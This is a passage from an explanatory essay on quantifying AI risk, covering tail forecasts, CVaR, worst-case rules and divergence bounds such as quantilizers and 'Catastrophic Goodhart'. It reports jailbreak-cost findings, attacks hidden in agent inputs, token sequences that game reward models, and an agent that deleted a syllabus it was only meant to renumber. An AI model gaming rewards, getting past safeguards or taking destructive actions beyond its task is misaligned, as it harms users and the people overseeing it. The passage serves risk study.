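
The theory allows three kinds of tail, and the team assumes the kind for which these points fall close to a line, so the logarithm of p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose 1 test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸ and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from −8 to −4, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 1 query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for 1 in 100,000. A developer who saw no failures in 1,000 queries could then expect 100,000 queries to include one that fails about a tenth of the time.

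The same line gives the share of queries above any chosen danger level. It also gives the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) if each query gets one response. That chance can be high even when every individual probability is low.

The team used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to make forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 when forecasting the chance of at least one failure. The main tests used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and four models of the Claude 3 generation. Across all sizes, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system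 seem safer than it is.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. To save computation, the team mostly forecast the probability of one fixed harmful text, which is far lower than the probability that the model gives any harmful answer at all. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

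The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source, and it can fail even when they do. If a dangerous kind of query makes up 1 in 10,000 of the total, a test set of 1,000 will probably contain none, and the line will describe only the other queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real prompts that WildChat marks as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested.

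### Training models to fail predictably

If scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common inputs can predict the rare scores well. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" part and a large "deployment" part. They forecast the deployment part's highest risk scores from the test part and adjust the model to make the forecast more accurate.

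In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret from users trying to extract it. The training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. In another experiment, an agent had to cross a grid that occasionally contained many traps, and the training reduced the error by a factor of 14.

A predictable failure is as harmful as a surprising one. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained the password model without their main safeguard, and with a fixed split of the inputs, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. With the safeguard, which blocks any adjustment that would directly raise an input's risk score, the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

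The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were artificial. The training also needs a deployment-sized set of inputs, so it would help most when a developer has to make many later forecasts from small tests. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer forecasting to importance sampling partly because importance sampling deliberately causes many failures, which could be dangerous if they are severe.

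### CVaR for language models and agents

Several groups applied CVaR to language models in 2026. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used three AI judges to score eleven models' responses to 901 socially sensitive prompts for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. It combined these into one risk score per response and compared models by CVaR at 95%, the average risk score of a model's roughly 45 worst responses.

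The argument for using CVaR is that averages hide important differences in the tail. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly the same average risk (0.46 and 0.45), but their CVaRs were 3.50 and 3.78. However, they are the only pair among the eleven models whose order changes when the models are ranked by CVaR instead of average risk, so a developer choosing among these models would have learned almost as much from the average. The scores are also not estimates of real-world harm, and a model could get a low score by refusing to answer.

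For agents, harm can build up over many steps. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, give each task a single risk budget. Before each step, their software samples several possible outcomes of the proposed action, scores the danger of each, and takes a weighted average of the worst ones, with the most weight on the most dangerous. With equal weights, this average would be the CVaR. The software compares the weighted average with the remaining budget, and each step's danger then reduces the budget for later steps. If the budget is 10 and earlier steps have used 7, an action with a weighted average of 4 exceeds the remaining budget, although it would have been within the budget at the start.

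With an agent running on Llama3-70B, this defence cut the success rate of attacks from 45.5% to 14.0% when they were hidden in material the agent reads, and from 87.8% to 43.5% when they were in the user's own request. These rates do not account for severity, so they do not measure how much the tail shrank. Sampling a few outcomes before each step will also usually miss a very rare one. For example, 20 sampled runs of System B would contain no deletion 98% of the time.

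Bourigault and colleagues try to estimate CVaR with less testing. Complete runs of a multi-step process rarely reach the steps where the worst outcomes begin, so their method restarts the process from chosen steps and devotes most of the testing to those that contribute most to the uncertainty in the CVaR. In one test, a model checked answers to financial questions in a sequence of six calls. A cautious version of the method had 29% to 64% of the squared error of complete runs for the same amount of testing. When failures were rare, choosing steps by their effect on the average worked at least as well, as the team's theorem would suggest.

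All of this work requires someone to choose which part of the distribution counts as the tail. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single model that a developer can set to different CVaR levels after training. At each level, it closely matches a model trained for that level alone. The paper gives no rule for choosing the level for a given deployment, but suggests that future work could infer it from the risks people accept in their own choices.

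### The case for worst-case criteria

A worst-case measure needs a stated set of possibilities. If the set contains inputs x, the measure is the largest loss, or largest expected loss, that any of them produces. If it contains probability distributions P, the measure is

max over P of E_P[loss]

The largest loss that System B can cause in one run is $1,000,000. If the developer knows only that the deletion rate lies between 0 and 0.002, the largest expected loss is $2,000 per run. Under the minimax rule, a decision-maker chooses the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Writers who count gains instead of losses call the same rule maximin.

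The clearest reason to use such a rule is that attackers choose their prompts, while average rates from simulated deployment describe what ordinary users will encounter. Suppose one ordinary request in a billion contains a phrase that always makes a system delete records. At $1,000,000 per deletion, the phrase adds only a tenth of a cent to the expected loss of each ordinary request, but an attacker who discovers it can use it in every request.

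Irreversible harm is another reason not to rely on an average over many runs. If the first deletion bankrupts the developer, it will never collect the gains from later runs that would have offset the loss.

A developer may also have no sound basis for assigning probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that this is common with the most advanced AI, and that even the list of possible harms is incomplete. Under minimax, the developer in the earlier release decision would disregard the 4% estimate and hold back, because releasing could lose $1.9 million and holding back could lose nothing.

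In *'We simply do not know'*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes three conditions for this kind of reasoning from the philosopher John Rawls. The decision-maker cannot assign reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. Rawls thought this reasoning worked best when all three conditions held to a high degree. A developer that could lose its whole business, and would gain little by releasing a month earlier, might meet them.

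### Objections to worst-case criteria

Nearly every language model has a terrible worst case if every possible input is allowed. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves a version of this for models whose behaviour is a mixture of a good component and a clearly distinguishable bad one. For these models, some prompt will bring out the bad behaviour even if the bad component has very little weight. The prompt length that the theorem guarantees to be enough grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of that weight, so reducing the weight from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million only about doubles the length.

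The UK's AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If every system can fail catastrophically on some input, a worst-case measure over all inputs gives them all the same score, so a developer cannot use it to choose between them.

Minimax also leaves out most of the benefits. *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) calls it a terrible rule for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. In the later essay, Sunstein imagines a technology that could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cost $10 million, with unknown probabilities. A regulator following minimax would ban it to avoid the $10 million loss. A society that followed the rule while facing many possible catastrophes could also spend everything it had on preventing one, leaving nothing for serious harms that were almost certain to happen.

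Some economists object that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow the rule. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes the probabilities are known, while the rule is meant for cases where they are unknown. The reply is sound when nothing is known about the probabilities, but Sunstein grants that the objection has force when they lie within a known, low range. A developer with test results is usually closer to this second case, at least for the uses it has tested.

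The expected loss can be infinite when losses have very heavy tails, meaning that enormous losses are not rare enough to offset their size. Suppose an incident costs $2,000 with probability 1/2, $4,000 with probability 1/4, $8,000 with probability 1/8, and so on without limit. Each possibility adds $1,000 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. CVaR is also infinite at every level because it is an average too, but VaR at 99% is $128,000. In a real test, the average loss would seem stable for a while and then jump whenever a larger incident occurred.

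Real losses have some upper limit, but in this example the expected loss would depend largely on that limit. With a limit of about $1 billion, the expected loss would be $21,000, and each doubling of the limit would add $1,000. *Maximin* lists heavy tails among the circumstances in which a worst-case rule can make sense, although Sunstein warns that avoiding the worst case may still cost too much.

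*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity in a conventional risk assessment appears to be infinite. Every option with such a chance would then have an infinite expected loss, so neither expected loss nor the worst case could rank these options. The paper instead uses a principle from British safety regulation, which requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer following that principle weighs each further safeguard against its cost, without needing a finite figure for the catastrophe.

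### Limiting the set of cases

The best reply to most of these objections is to consider a smaller set of cases. For example, a developer can limit how much effort it assumes attackers will make. AISI found that, for certain kinds of request, the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart differed 40-fold. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (July 2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, reported a similar contrast. The estimated cost of finding a reusable way past a model's safeguards ranged from about $58 for one model to more than $14,200 for two others, where the search found no such method. By considering only what an attacker could achieve for $1,000, a developer can rank models that would tie if attackers had unlimited resources.

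The ranking holds only for the attacks in the set. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that resisting these attacks does not certify a model as safe, and that skilled attackers would probably find many more weaknesses.

A developer who doesn't know the exact probabilities can still put bounds on them. Suppose the evidence in the release decision puts the chance of a flaw between 1% and 4%. The worst expected result of releasing is then a gain of $20,000, so even a cautious developer should release. If the range is 1% to 8%, the worst expected result is a loss of $60,000, and a developer following minimax should hold back.

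Testing can narrow such a range. A system with a deletion rate of 0.3% would have only about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 test runs without a deletion. After 1,000 clean runs, a developer might therefore consider only rates up to 0.3%. If each deletion costs $1,000,000, the worst expected loss is then $3,000 per run. After 100,000 clean runs, the limit would be about 0.003% and the worst expected loss $30 per run. These limits apply only to inputs like the ones tested.

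Some limits come from the system's design. If the developer removes System B's permission to delete records, no prompt can make it delete them. The worst case over all inputs then becomes a useful measure, because it covers what the system can do and not just what it might try to do. The limit is only as reliable as the permission controls, and it covers no other kind of harm.

Leaving cases out can also hide a real danger. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose work Sunstein discusses, would apply the worst-case rule only to threats that are in some sense realistic. That excludes far-fetched threats, but someone has to decide which ones are far-fetched. Sunstein notes that earlier writers used genetically modified crops and nuclear power as examples of where the rule should apply, and that these examples now look badly out of date. A developer could make the opposite mistake and exclude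 a failure because nobody has seen it yet.

A developer can take account of benefits by setting a limit on the worst-case loss and choosing the option with the highest expected gain among those within the limit. Sunstein cites experiments in which most people preferred a similar rule for dividing income, which maximises the average provided that nobody falls below a minimum. Abhishek and colleagues likewise suggest excluding any model whose CVaR exceeds a stated tolerance. The developer still has to choose the tolerance, but can base it on how large a loss the company and its customers could recover from.

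A developer can also limit the set to distributions close to the one it has tested, such as those within a stated KL divergence of it.

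## When a small divergence limits harm and when it does not

Limiting the worst case to distributions near a tested one makes sense only if a small divergence limits harm. KL divergence alone doesn't support this assumption, which a developer also makes when treating a new version of a system as safe because it behaves almost exactly like the old one.

Suppose the old version deletes a customer's records in one run in a million, at a cost of $1,000,000, and the new version does so in one run in a thousand. The expected loss rises from $1 to $1,000 per run. The divergence of the new version from the old is

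0.001 × log₂(0.001 / 0.000001) + 0.999 × log₂(0.999 / 0.999999) = 0.0085 bits

When System A dropped half of its 1,024 harmless wordings, the divergence was 1 bit, nearly 120 times as much, but the expected loss stayed at zero. The deletion adds little to the divergence because the formula multiplies its new probability, 0.001, by the logarithm of the thousandfold increase, which is only about 10.

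A developer who estimates the divergence from sampled runs may miss this small change. Like System B, the new version has a 37% chance of deleting nothing in 1,000 runs, and the estimate would then be slightly below zero.

A divergence can still limit harm if the developer also knows something about the losses.

### Pinsker's inequality

Pinsker's inequality limits how much the probability of any event A can differ between two distributions:

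|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √(D(P‖Q) / 2)

The divergence here is in nats. If every loss lies between zero and some maximum, the two expected losses can differ by at most that maximum times the right-hand side. In the deletion example, 0.0085 bits is 0.0059 nats, so probabilities can differ by at most 0.054. With a maximum loss of $1,000,000, the expected loss can rise by at most about $54,000, and it actually rose by $999.

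The left-hand side is the same whichever version comes first, so the developer can calculate the divergence in both orders and use the smaller result. The old version's divergence from the new one is 0.0014 bits, which lowers the limit to about $22,000. To guarantee a rise of no more than $1,000, the developer would need a divergence below about 3 millionths of a bit.

The inequality is more useful when nothing very bad can happen. If the worst reply a chatbot can give costs $10, a divergence of 0.0085 bits means the expected cost can rise by at most 54 cents per reply.

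### Limiting how much likelier a behaviour becomes

Suppose no behaviour is more than k times as likely under the new version P as under the old version Q. If no loss is negative, the expected loss can grow at most k-fold:

E_P[L] = Σ P(x) L(x) ≤ Σ k Q(x) L(x) = k E_Q[L]

In the deletion example, k is 1,000, so the limit is $1,000, which equals the new expected loss. When System A drops half its wordings, k is 2, so the limit is 2 × $0 = $0.

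Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used this idea to design a method of choosing actions, summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action may choose one that scores well only because the score leaves out some harm. Taylor's "quantilizer" starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If 1 in 100,000 of a person's actions would cause $1,000,000 of harm, the expected harm is $10 per action. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of those actions has an expected harm of at most $100 per action, even if every harmful action ranks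 at the top.

This quantilizer's KL divergence from the base distribution is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which is about 390 times the divergence in the deletion example. Yet the quantilizer can increase harm at most tenfold, while harm in the deletion example increased a thousandfold.

Taylor also proved that quantilizers achieve the highest expected score for a given limit on k. Many other methods combine the score with a penalty for unusual actions. The essay *when to use quantilization* points out that an agent maximising this combination tends to settle on a single action, which may be extremely rare in the base distribution. The penalty therefore puts no useful limit on hidden harm.

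The k-fold limit fails if losses can be negative, that is, if some unscored effects are benefits. Suppose half the base actions do $1,000,000 of unscored harm and the other half do $1,000,000 of unscored good. The base distribution's expected loss is zero. A policy that picks only from the harmful half makes no action more than twice as likely, but its expected loss is $1,000,000. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee.

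The limit also weakens over a series of choices. If a harm requires six steps and each can become ten times as likely, the whole sequence can become a million times as likely. MIRI likewise reports that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with flawed scores. The quantilizers earned higher true scores than agents trained to maximise the flawed scores, which exploited the flaws in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation in only one game, and the guarantee applied only in a different one. The quantilizers had to learn from a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, so they only approximated the method in the theorems.

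Best-of-n sampling, a common way of using language models, has the same kind of guarantee. Software draws n responses and keeps the one that scores highest. No response can become more than n times as likely as in a single draw, so choosing the best of 16 raises expected harm at most 16-fold, however bad the scoring is.

### The worst expected loss within a given KL divergence

A third bound uses the KL divergence together with the old version's whole distribution of losses. For any positive number λ,

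E_P[L] ≤ (D(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[e^(λL)]) / λ

The divergence is again in nats. The second term is the logarithm of an exponential average, which weights large losses far more heavily than small ones, with λ controlling how much more. Minimising the right-hand side over λ gives the worst expected loss under any distribution within that divergence. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) covers such calculations for KL and many other divergences.

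In the deletion example, the best λ is about 6.9 per million dollars. The exponential average is then 1.001, and its logarithm is 0.001. Adding the divergence of 0.0059 nats (0.0085 bits) gives 0.0069, and dividing by λ gives a bound of $1,000 on the expected harm. The new version's expected harm equals this bound, so no version within 0.0085 bits of the old one can be worse.

The same calculation gives limits for other divergences from the old version:

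| KL divergence from the old version | Highest possible deletion rate | Worst expected loss per run | Limit from Pinsker's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 bits | 1 in 6,000 | $168 | $18,600 |
| 0.0085 bits | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $54,400 |
| 0.1 bits | 1 in 116 | $8,600 | $186,000 |
| 1 bit | 1 in 15 | $68,000 | $589,000 |

A safer old version reduces the new version's worst-case expected loss surprisingly little. If the old version had deleted records once in a billion runs instead of once in a million, its expected loss would have been a tenth of a cent, but the worst expected loss for a new version within 0.0085 bits of it would still be $488, about half the worst case at the original rate.

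### Heavy tails and "Catastrophic Goodhart"

The bound is useless when the exponential average is infinite. This happens at every λ when the losses have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a loss above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the problem lies in KL divergence itself, not just in this bound. They study training on human preferences with a KL penalty, where a reward model scores the language model's responses. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

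Their Theorem 1 shows that, for any heavy-tailed reference distribution with a finite mean, some other distribution has a mean as high as one likes and a divergence from the reference as small as one likes. They prove this by raising the probability of exceeding a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. Values above t then add at least c to the mean, however large t is. As t grows, the divergence shrinks to zero because the change affects fewer and fewer cases.

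The theorem also applies to losses. Suppose the chance that an incident costs more than x dollars is (1,000/x)² for any x above 1,000, so the average cost is $2,000. Each row of the table shows an increase in the chance of exceeding a threshold that is large enough to bring the average to about $22,000.

| Threshold | Old chance of exceeding it | New chance | KL divergence | Highest average at that divergence if the tail were exponential |
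|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 0.12 bits | $2,924 |
| $100 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0018 bits | $2,103 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 1 million | 0.000025 bits | $2,012 |

The last column illustrates Theorem 2, which covers light-tailed distributions. For these, limiting the divergence also limits the mean, and the mean approaches its original value as the divergence shrinks to zero. The column assumes that incident costs are exponentially distributed with the same $2,000 average.

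In preference training, the reward is the true quality of a response plus the reward model's error. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality is light-tailed, some policies get a very high reward with almost no divergence, yet their responses are no better than before training. Kwa and colleagues prove only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. They also prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty can raise quality without limit.

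They concede that independence probably fails in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) drops the independence assumption and distinguishes several strengths of Goodhart's law.

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the score distributions for two small open reward models of the time, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, though Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They then ran a search for sequences with unusually high Starling scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one it found 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats, or 19 bits, and would raise the average score by only about 0.02.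 KL divergence was therefore a reasonable safeguard for these models, at least against anything the search could find.

### Divergences that count large increases more heavily

KL divergence is one of a family called Rényi divergences. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1 / (α − 1)) log₂ Σ Q(x) (P(x) / Q(x))^α

As α approaches 1, Rényi divergence becomes KL divergence, and as α grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of k, the largest factor by which any behaviour became more likely. Higher orders give more weight to large increases in probability, which reverses the ranking of the two changes from the start of the section.

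| Order | Deletion rises from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 | System A drops half its wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL divergence) | 0.0085 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 1.00 bits | 1 bit |
| 4 | 6.6 bits | 1 bit |
| Infinite | 9.97 bits | 1 bit |

Like KL divergence, the higher orders depend only on probabilities, so they too need information about losses before they can limit harm. Order 2 is closely related to another measure, the chi-squared divergence χ², which is the sum of P(x)²/Q(x), minus 1. It gives the bound

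E_P[L] − E_Q[L] ≤ √χ² × (standard deviation of the loss under Q)

In the deletion example, χ² is 0.998 and the standard deviation is $1,000, so the limit is $999, which equals the actual rise. For System A's wordings, the standard deviation is zero, so the limit is also zero.

This bound still works for many heavy-tailed losses, since it requires only a finite standard deviation. More generally, a divergence of order α gives a finite limit if the average of the loss raised to the power α/(α − 1) is finite. The incident costs above have an infinite average square, so order 2 does not give a finite limit for them, but order 3 does.

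*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for preference training. If the tails of the rewards shrink roughly like e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ, a limit on a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits the average reward. The condition covers some heavy tails, but not tails like those of the incident costs.

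They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model and used a stronger reward model to check the results. To create heavy tails, they raised the scores to powers of up to 10. With a KL penalty, scores from the stronger reward model rose at first and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, those scores generally rose and levelled off.

In a second experiment, the heavy tails came from an attack that searches for token sequences, often nonsense, that a reward model scores highly. With the KL penalty, the target score again kept rising after a separate reward model's score had begun to fall, but with penalties of orders 2 and 4 the two scores rose together. So a reward model can have light tails on ordinary text, as Kwa and colleagues mostly found, and still give extreme scores to text that training selects for.

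Part of the advantage may come simply from stronger penalties. Zhang and colleagues used the same penalty weight for every order, and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the higher orders penalised the same change at least as heavily as the lower ones did. The checkers were also reward models, not people.

### Similar actions with different outcomes

For agents, the developer must also decide whether the divergence compares the policies' actions or the situations they reach. In a simulator of diabetes patients described in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step stays close to it in its actions, but the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw et al. therefore recommend comparing how often each policy reaches each situation. For a chatbot that gives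 a single reply, the two comparisons are equivalent.

Their main theorem uses the chi-squared divergence between those frequencies. Let r be the correlation between the score used in training and the true goal, measured on the base policy's behaviour. With all gains in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

If r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the score has risen by 0.9, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.8, or 0.375. If the score has risen by only 0.5, this minimum is negative, so the true result could be worse than before.

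In the diabetes simulator, the base policy's true score was −72,600. Training with a KL penalty on actions did not improve on this, scoring −73,400, while a KL penalty on situations and actions together scored −48,900. Replacing KL with chi-squared improved this only slightly, to −47,600, so what the penalty compared mattered much more here than which divergence it used. In preference training of a language model, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, but KL's results varied by about 0.27 between runs, so the difference could be chance.

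### What else the developer must know

Each divergence limits harm only when the developer combines it with certain facts about the losses:

| Measure of change | What else the developer must know | Limit on expected loss in the deletion example |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, with Pinsker's inequality | The old expected loss and the largest possible loss | $54,000 |
| KL divergence, with the exponential average | The old version's whole distribution of losses, which must have a light tail | $1,000 |
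| Chi-squared divergence | The old version's expected loss and standard deviation | $1,000 |
| Largest increase in likelihood, k | The old version's expected loss, with no negative losses | $1,000 |

The last row requires the least knowledge about losses, but k is hard to measure. A developer can calculate the increase for any response it has sampled, but the largest increase may be for one it has not. The limit is most reliable when the system's method of choosing responses guarantees it, as in best-of-n sampling.

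The old expected loss is also uncertain. After 1,000 clean runs, an expected loss of $3,000 per run was still plausible, and this could rise to $48,000 if the developer chose the best of 16 responses.

An average over ordinary prompts can also hide a dangerous change on a single prompt. In the earlier example, a phrase found in one request in a billion always triggers a deletion. If the old version deleted records in one in a million such requests, the new version's divergence on them is 20 bits, but this adds only 0.00000002 bits to the average. Best-of-n sampling can multiply the failure rate by at most n on any prompt, including an attacker's. But that limit depends on the old version's failure rate on the same prompt, which ordinary tests are unlikely to have measured.

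## Whether uncertainty over harmless variation should count

When System A drops half its wordings, the KL divergence is 1 bit and nobody is better or worse off. The wordings are an example of harmless variation, meaning differences in behaviour that make no difference to the loss under any decision open to the developer. There is a short argument for leaving such variation out of a measure of uncertainty:

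- A measure meant for a decision should respond only to what could change the decision or its cost.
- Harmless variation has the same loss whatever the developer decides.
- So harmless variation should add nothing to the measure.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is true by definition, so a critic has to reject the first premise or show that some seemingly harmless variation does harm. The first premise applies only to measures meant to inform a decision. Lindley's experimenters wanted knowledge of the world rather than help with a decision, so they have no reason to accept it.

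### Splitting entropy by loss

To make the argument exact, put two behaviours in the same group if they have the same loss under every available decision. If X is the behaviour and G is its group, the entropy splits into two parts:

H(X) = H(G) + Σ P(g) H(X | G = g)

H(G) is the uncertainty about which group the behaviour will fall into. The sum is the average uncertainty left for someone who knows the group but not the exact behaviour. The expected loss of a decision a depends only on the groups:

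E[L(X, a)] = Σ P(g) L(g, a)

The probabilities of behaviours within a group don't appear in this formula, so changing them cannot affect the expected loss of any decision or which decision is best. CVaR depends only on the groups for the same reason.

| | Total entropy | Between groups | Within groups | Expected loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 bits | 0 | 10 bits | $0 |
| System B | 0.011 bits | 0.011 bits | 0 | $1,000 |
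| System A's wordings, with a deletion in 1 run in 1,000 | 10.001 bits | 0.011 bits | 9.99 bits | $1,000 |

All of System A's entropy lies within one group. The system in the last row is as dangerous as System B. Its total entropy is almost the same as A's, but its entropy between groups is the same as B's.

How behaviours should be grouped depends on which decisions are available. Suppose a system can delete records with either of two commands, and each deletion costs $1,000,000. If the developer can only release or withdraw the system, both commands belong in one group, and the variation between them is harmless even though both commands are very harmful. If the developer can also install a filter that blocks one of the commands, the two commands belong in different groups. Semantic entropy instead groups behaviours by meaning, so it would put recommendations of two equally good restaurants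 in different groups.

KL divergence also splits into a within-group part and a between-group part. When System A drops half its wordings, the entire 1 bit is within a group. When a deletion rate rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the entire 0.0085 bits is between groups. A developer who looked only at the between-group part would rank these two changes correctly.

Even with grouping, entropy does not measure harm. Suppose a system gives a customer an unearned $1 voucher in half its runs. Its entropy between groups is 1 bit, nearly 90 times System B's, while its expected loss is 50 cents. As before, swapping the probabilities of System B's reply and deletion leaves its entropy unchanged.

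Grouping by identical losses is also sensitive to trivial differences between them. If System A's wordings differ slightly in length, each might waste a different amount of the customer's time, worth at most a hundredth of a cent. The 1,024 wordings then form 1,024 groups, and the entropy between groups rises from 0 to 10 bits, while the expected loss rises by no more than a hundredth of a cent. A developer could round the losses first, but deciding how large a difference matters requires a judgement about severity.

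### Grouping by the best action

Niu and Zhang (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information*, group signals that mean the same thing, then merge meanings that have the same best action for the receiver. The pragmatic entropy is the entropy over the resulting groups. Merging cannot increase entropy, so pragmatic entropy is at most the entropy over meanings, which is at most the entropy over signals.

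Their first example is a self-driving car approaching a traffic light, which is green with probability 0.6, yellow with probability 0.3 and red with probability 0.1. The entropy over colours is 1.295 bits. The table gives the benefit of each action:

| Light | Go | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Green | +10 | −5 |
| Yellow | −2 | +1 |
| Red | −100 | +5 |

Niu and Zhang group green and yellow as "proceed with caution". On average, going is better than stopping for that pair, so the groups are "go" (0.9) and "stop" (0.1), and the pragmatic entropy is 0.469 bits. They conclude that the car need not distinguish green from yellow.

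The table contradicts this, because at a yellow light stopping is worth 3 more than going. Their theory also requires every signal in a meaning group to have the same best action, and requires the user to split any group that fails. Applying that rule moves yellow to "stop", which doubles the pragmatic entropy to 0.971 bits and raises the average benefit of driving from 5.9 to 6.8.

Even with the correction, the size of the −100 payoff for driving through a red light doesn't affect the entropy. If the payoff were −10, stopping at red would still be best and the pragmatic entropy would still be 0.971 bits. But the value of seeing the light would fall from 9.0 to 2.4, because a car that couldn't see it would do fairly well by always going. In the release decision, the best action is to release a sound system and hold back a flawed one, so at a 4% chance of a flaw the pragmatic entropy is 0.24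 bits. It stays at 0.24 bits if a flawed release costs $19 million instead of $1.9 million, although at the higher cost the developer should hold the system back.

Niu and Zhang prove that pragmatic entropy is the smallest average number of bits needed to tell a receiver which action is best. This is useful to an engineer designing a radio link to the car, who wants to send as few bits as possible. Pragmatic entropy successfully removes harmless variation, but it doesn't measure how bad a wrong action would be, which a developer deciding on a release needs to know. For that, Niu and Zhang define a separate value of information, which uses the benefits.

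### Predicting the result without the moves

An observer can be very uncertain about what a system will do and almost certain of the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport. The visitor doesn't know the city and can't predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight at each junction. If the three choices are equally likely at each of ten junctions, the entropy over routes is about 16 bits, but the visitor is still sure that they will reach the airport.

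Yudkowsky later named this state of mind Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, explains why this uncertainty should be common with highly capable systems. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. As a chess program improves, an observer becomes less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. A reader of the entry objects that a person could work through the program's calculations by hand, so the principle needs a limit on time. Developers face such a limit because they can run a system on any input they think of, but not on every possible input in advance.

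Vingean uncertainty supports leaving out harmless variation, because entropy over moves would be higher for a stronger chess program even when the result is almost certain. But when a friend drives a visitor to the airport, the visitor's confidence that they will arrive depends on knowing that the friend wants to get there and can drive there. A developer often doesn't know an AI system's goals this well. Confidence in the result is also not reassuring if the result is bad, as a Deep Blue win would be for anyone who had bet on its opponent.

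The probabilities of individual moves may also be of little help in predicting the result. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov playing chess against a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky would predict either player's move by guessing the best one, so his prediction for a given position would be the same for both, yet he would expect Kasparov to win. A comment on the essay contrasts this with a pinball machine, where the probabilities of each bounce are enough to prove that the ball will reach the bottom. A developer with good estimates of an agent's next step at every point might be in either situation. If the estimates come from many recorded runs, the developer can use them to work out how a run is likely to end. If they are guesses about what a capable agent would do, the developer needs separate evidence about where the agent's steps lead.

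In chess, only the result affects the score, so all routes to a given result belong in the same group. Agents that act in the real world can also do damage along the way. A friend who ran every red light would still reach the airport but would endanger people, and the agent that deleted a professor's syllabus was only supposed to renumber pages. A developer can treat different routes to the same result as harmless variation only if the routes themselves do no damage.

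### Number lists that passed on a preference

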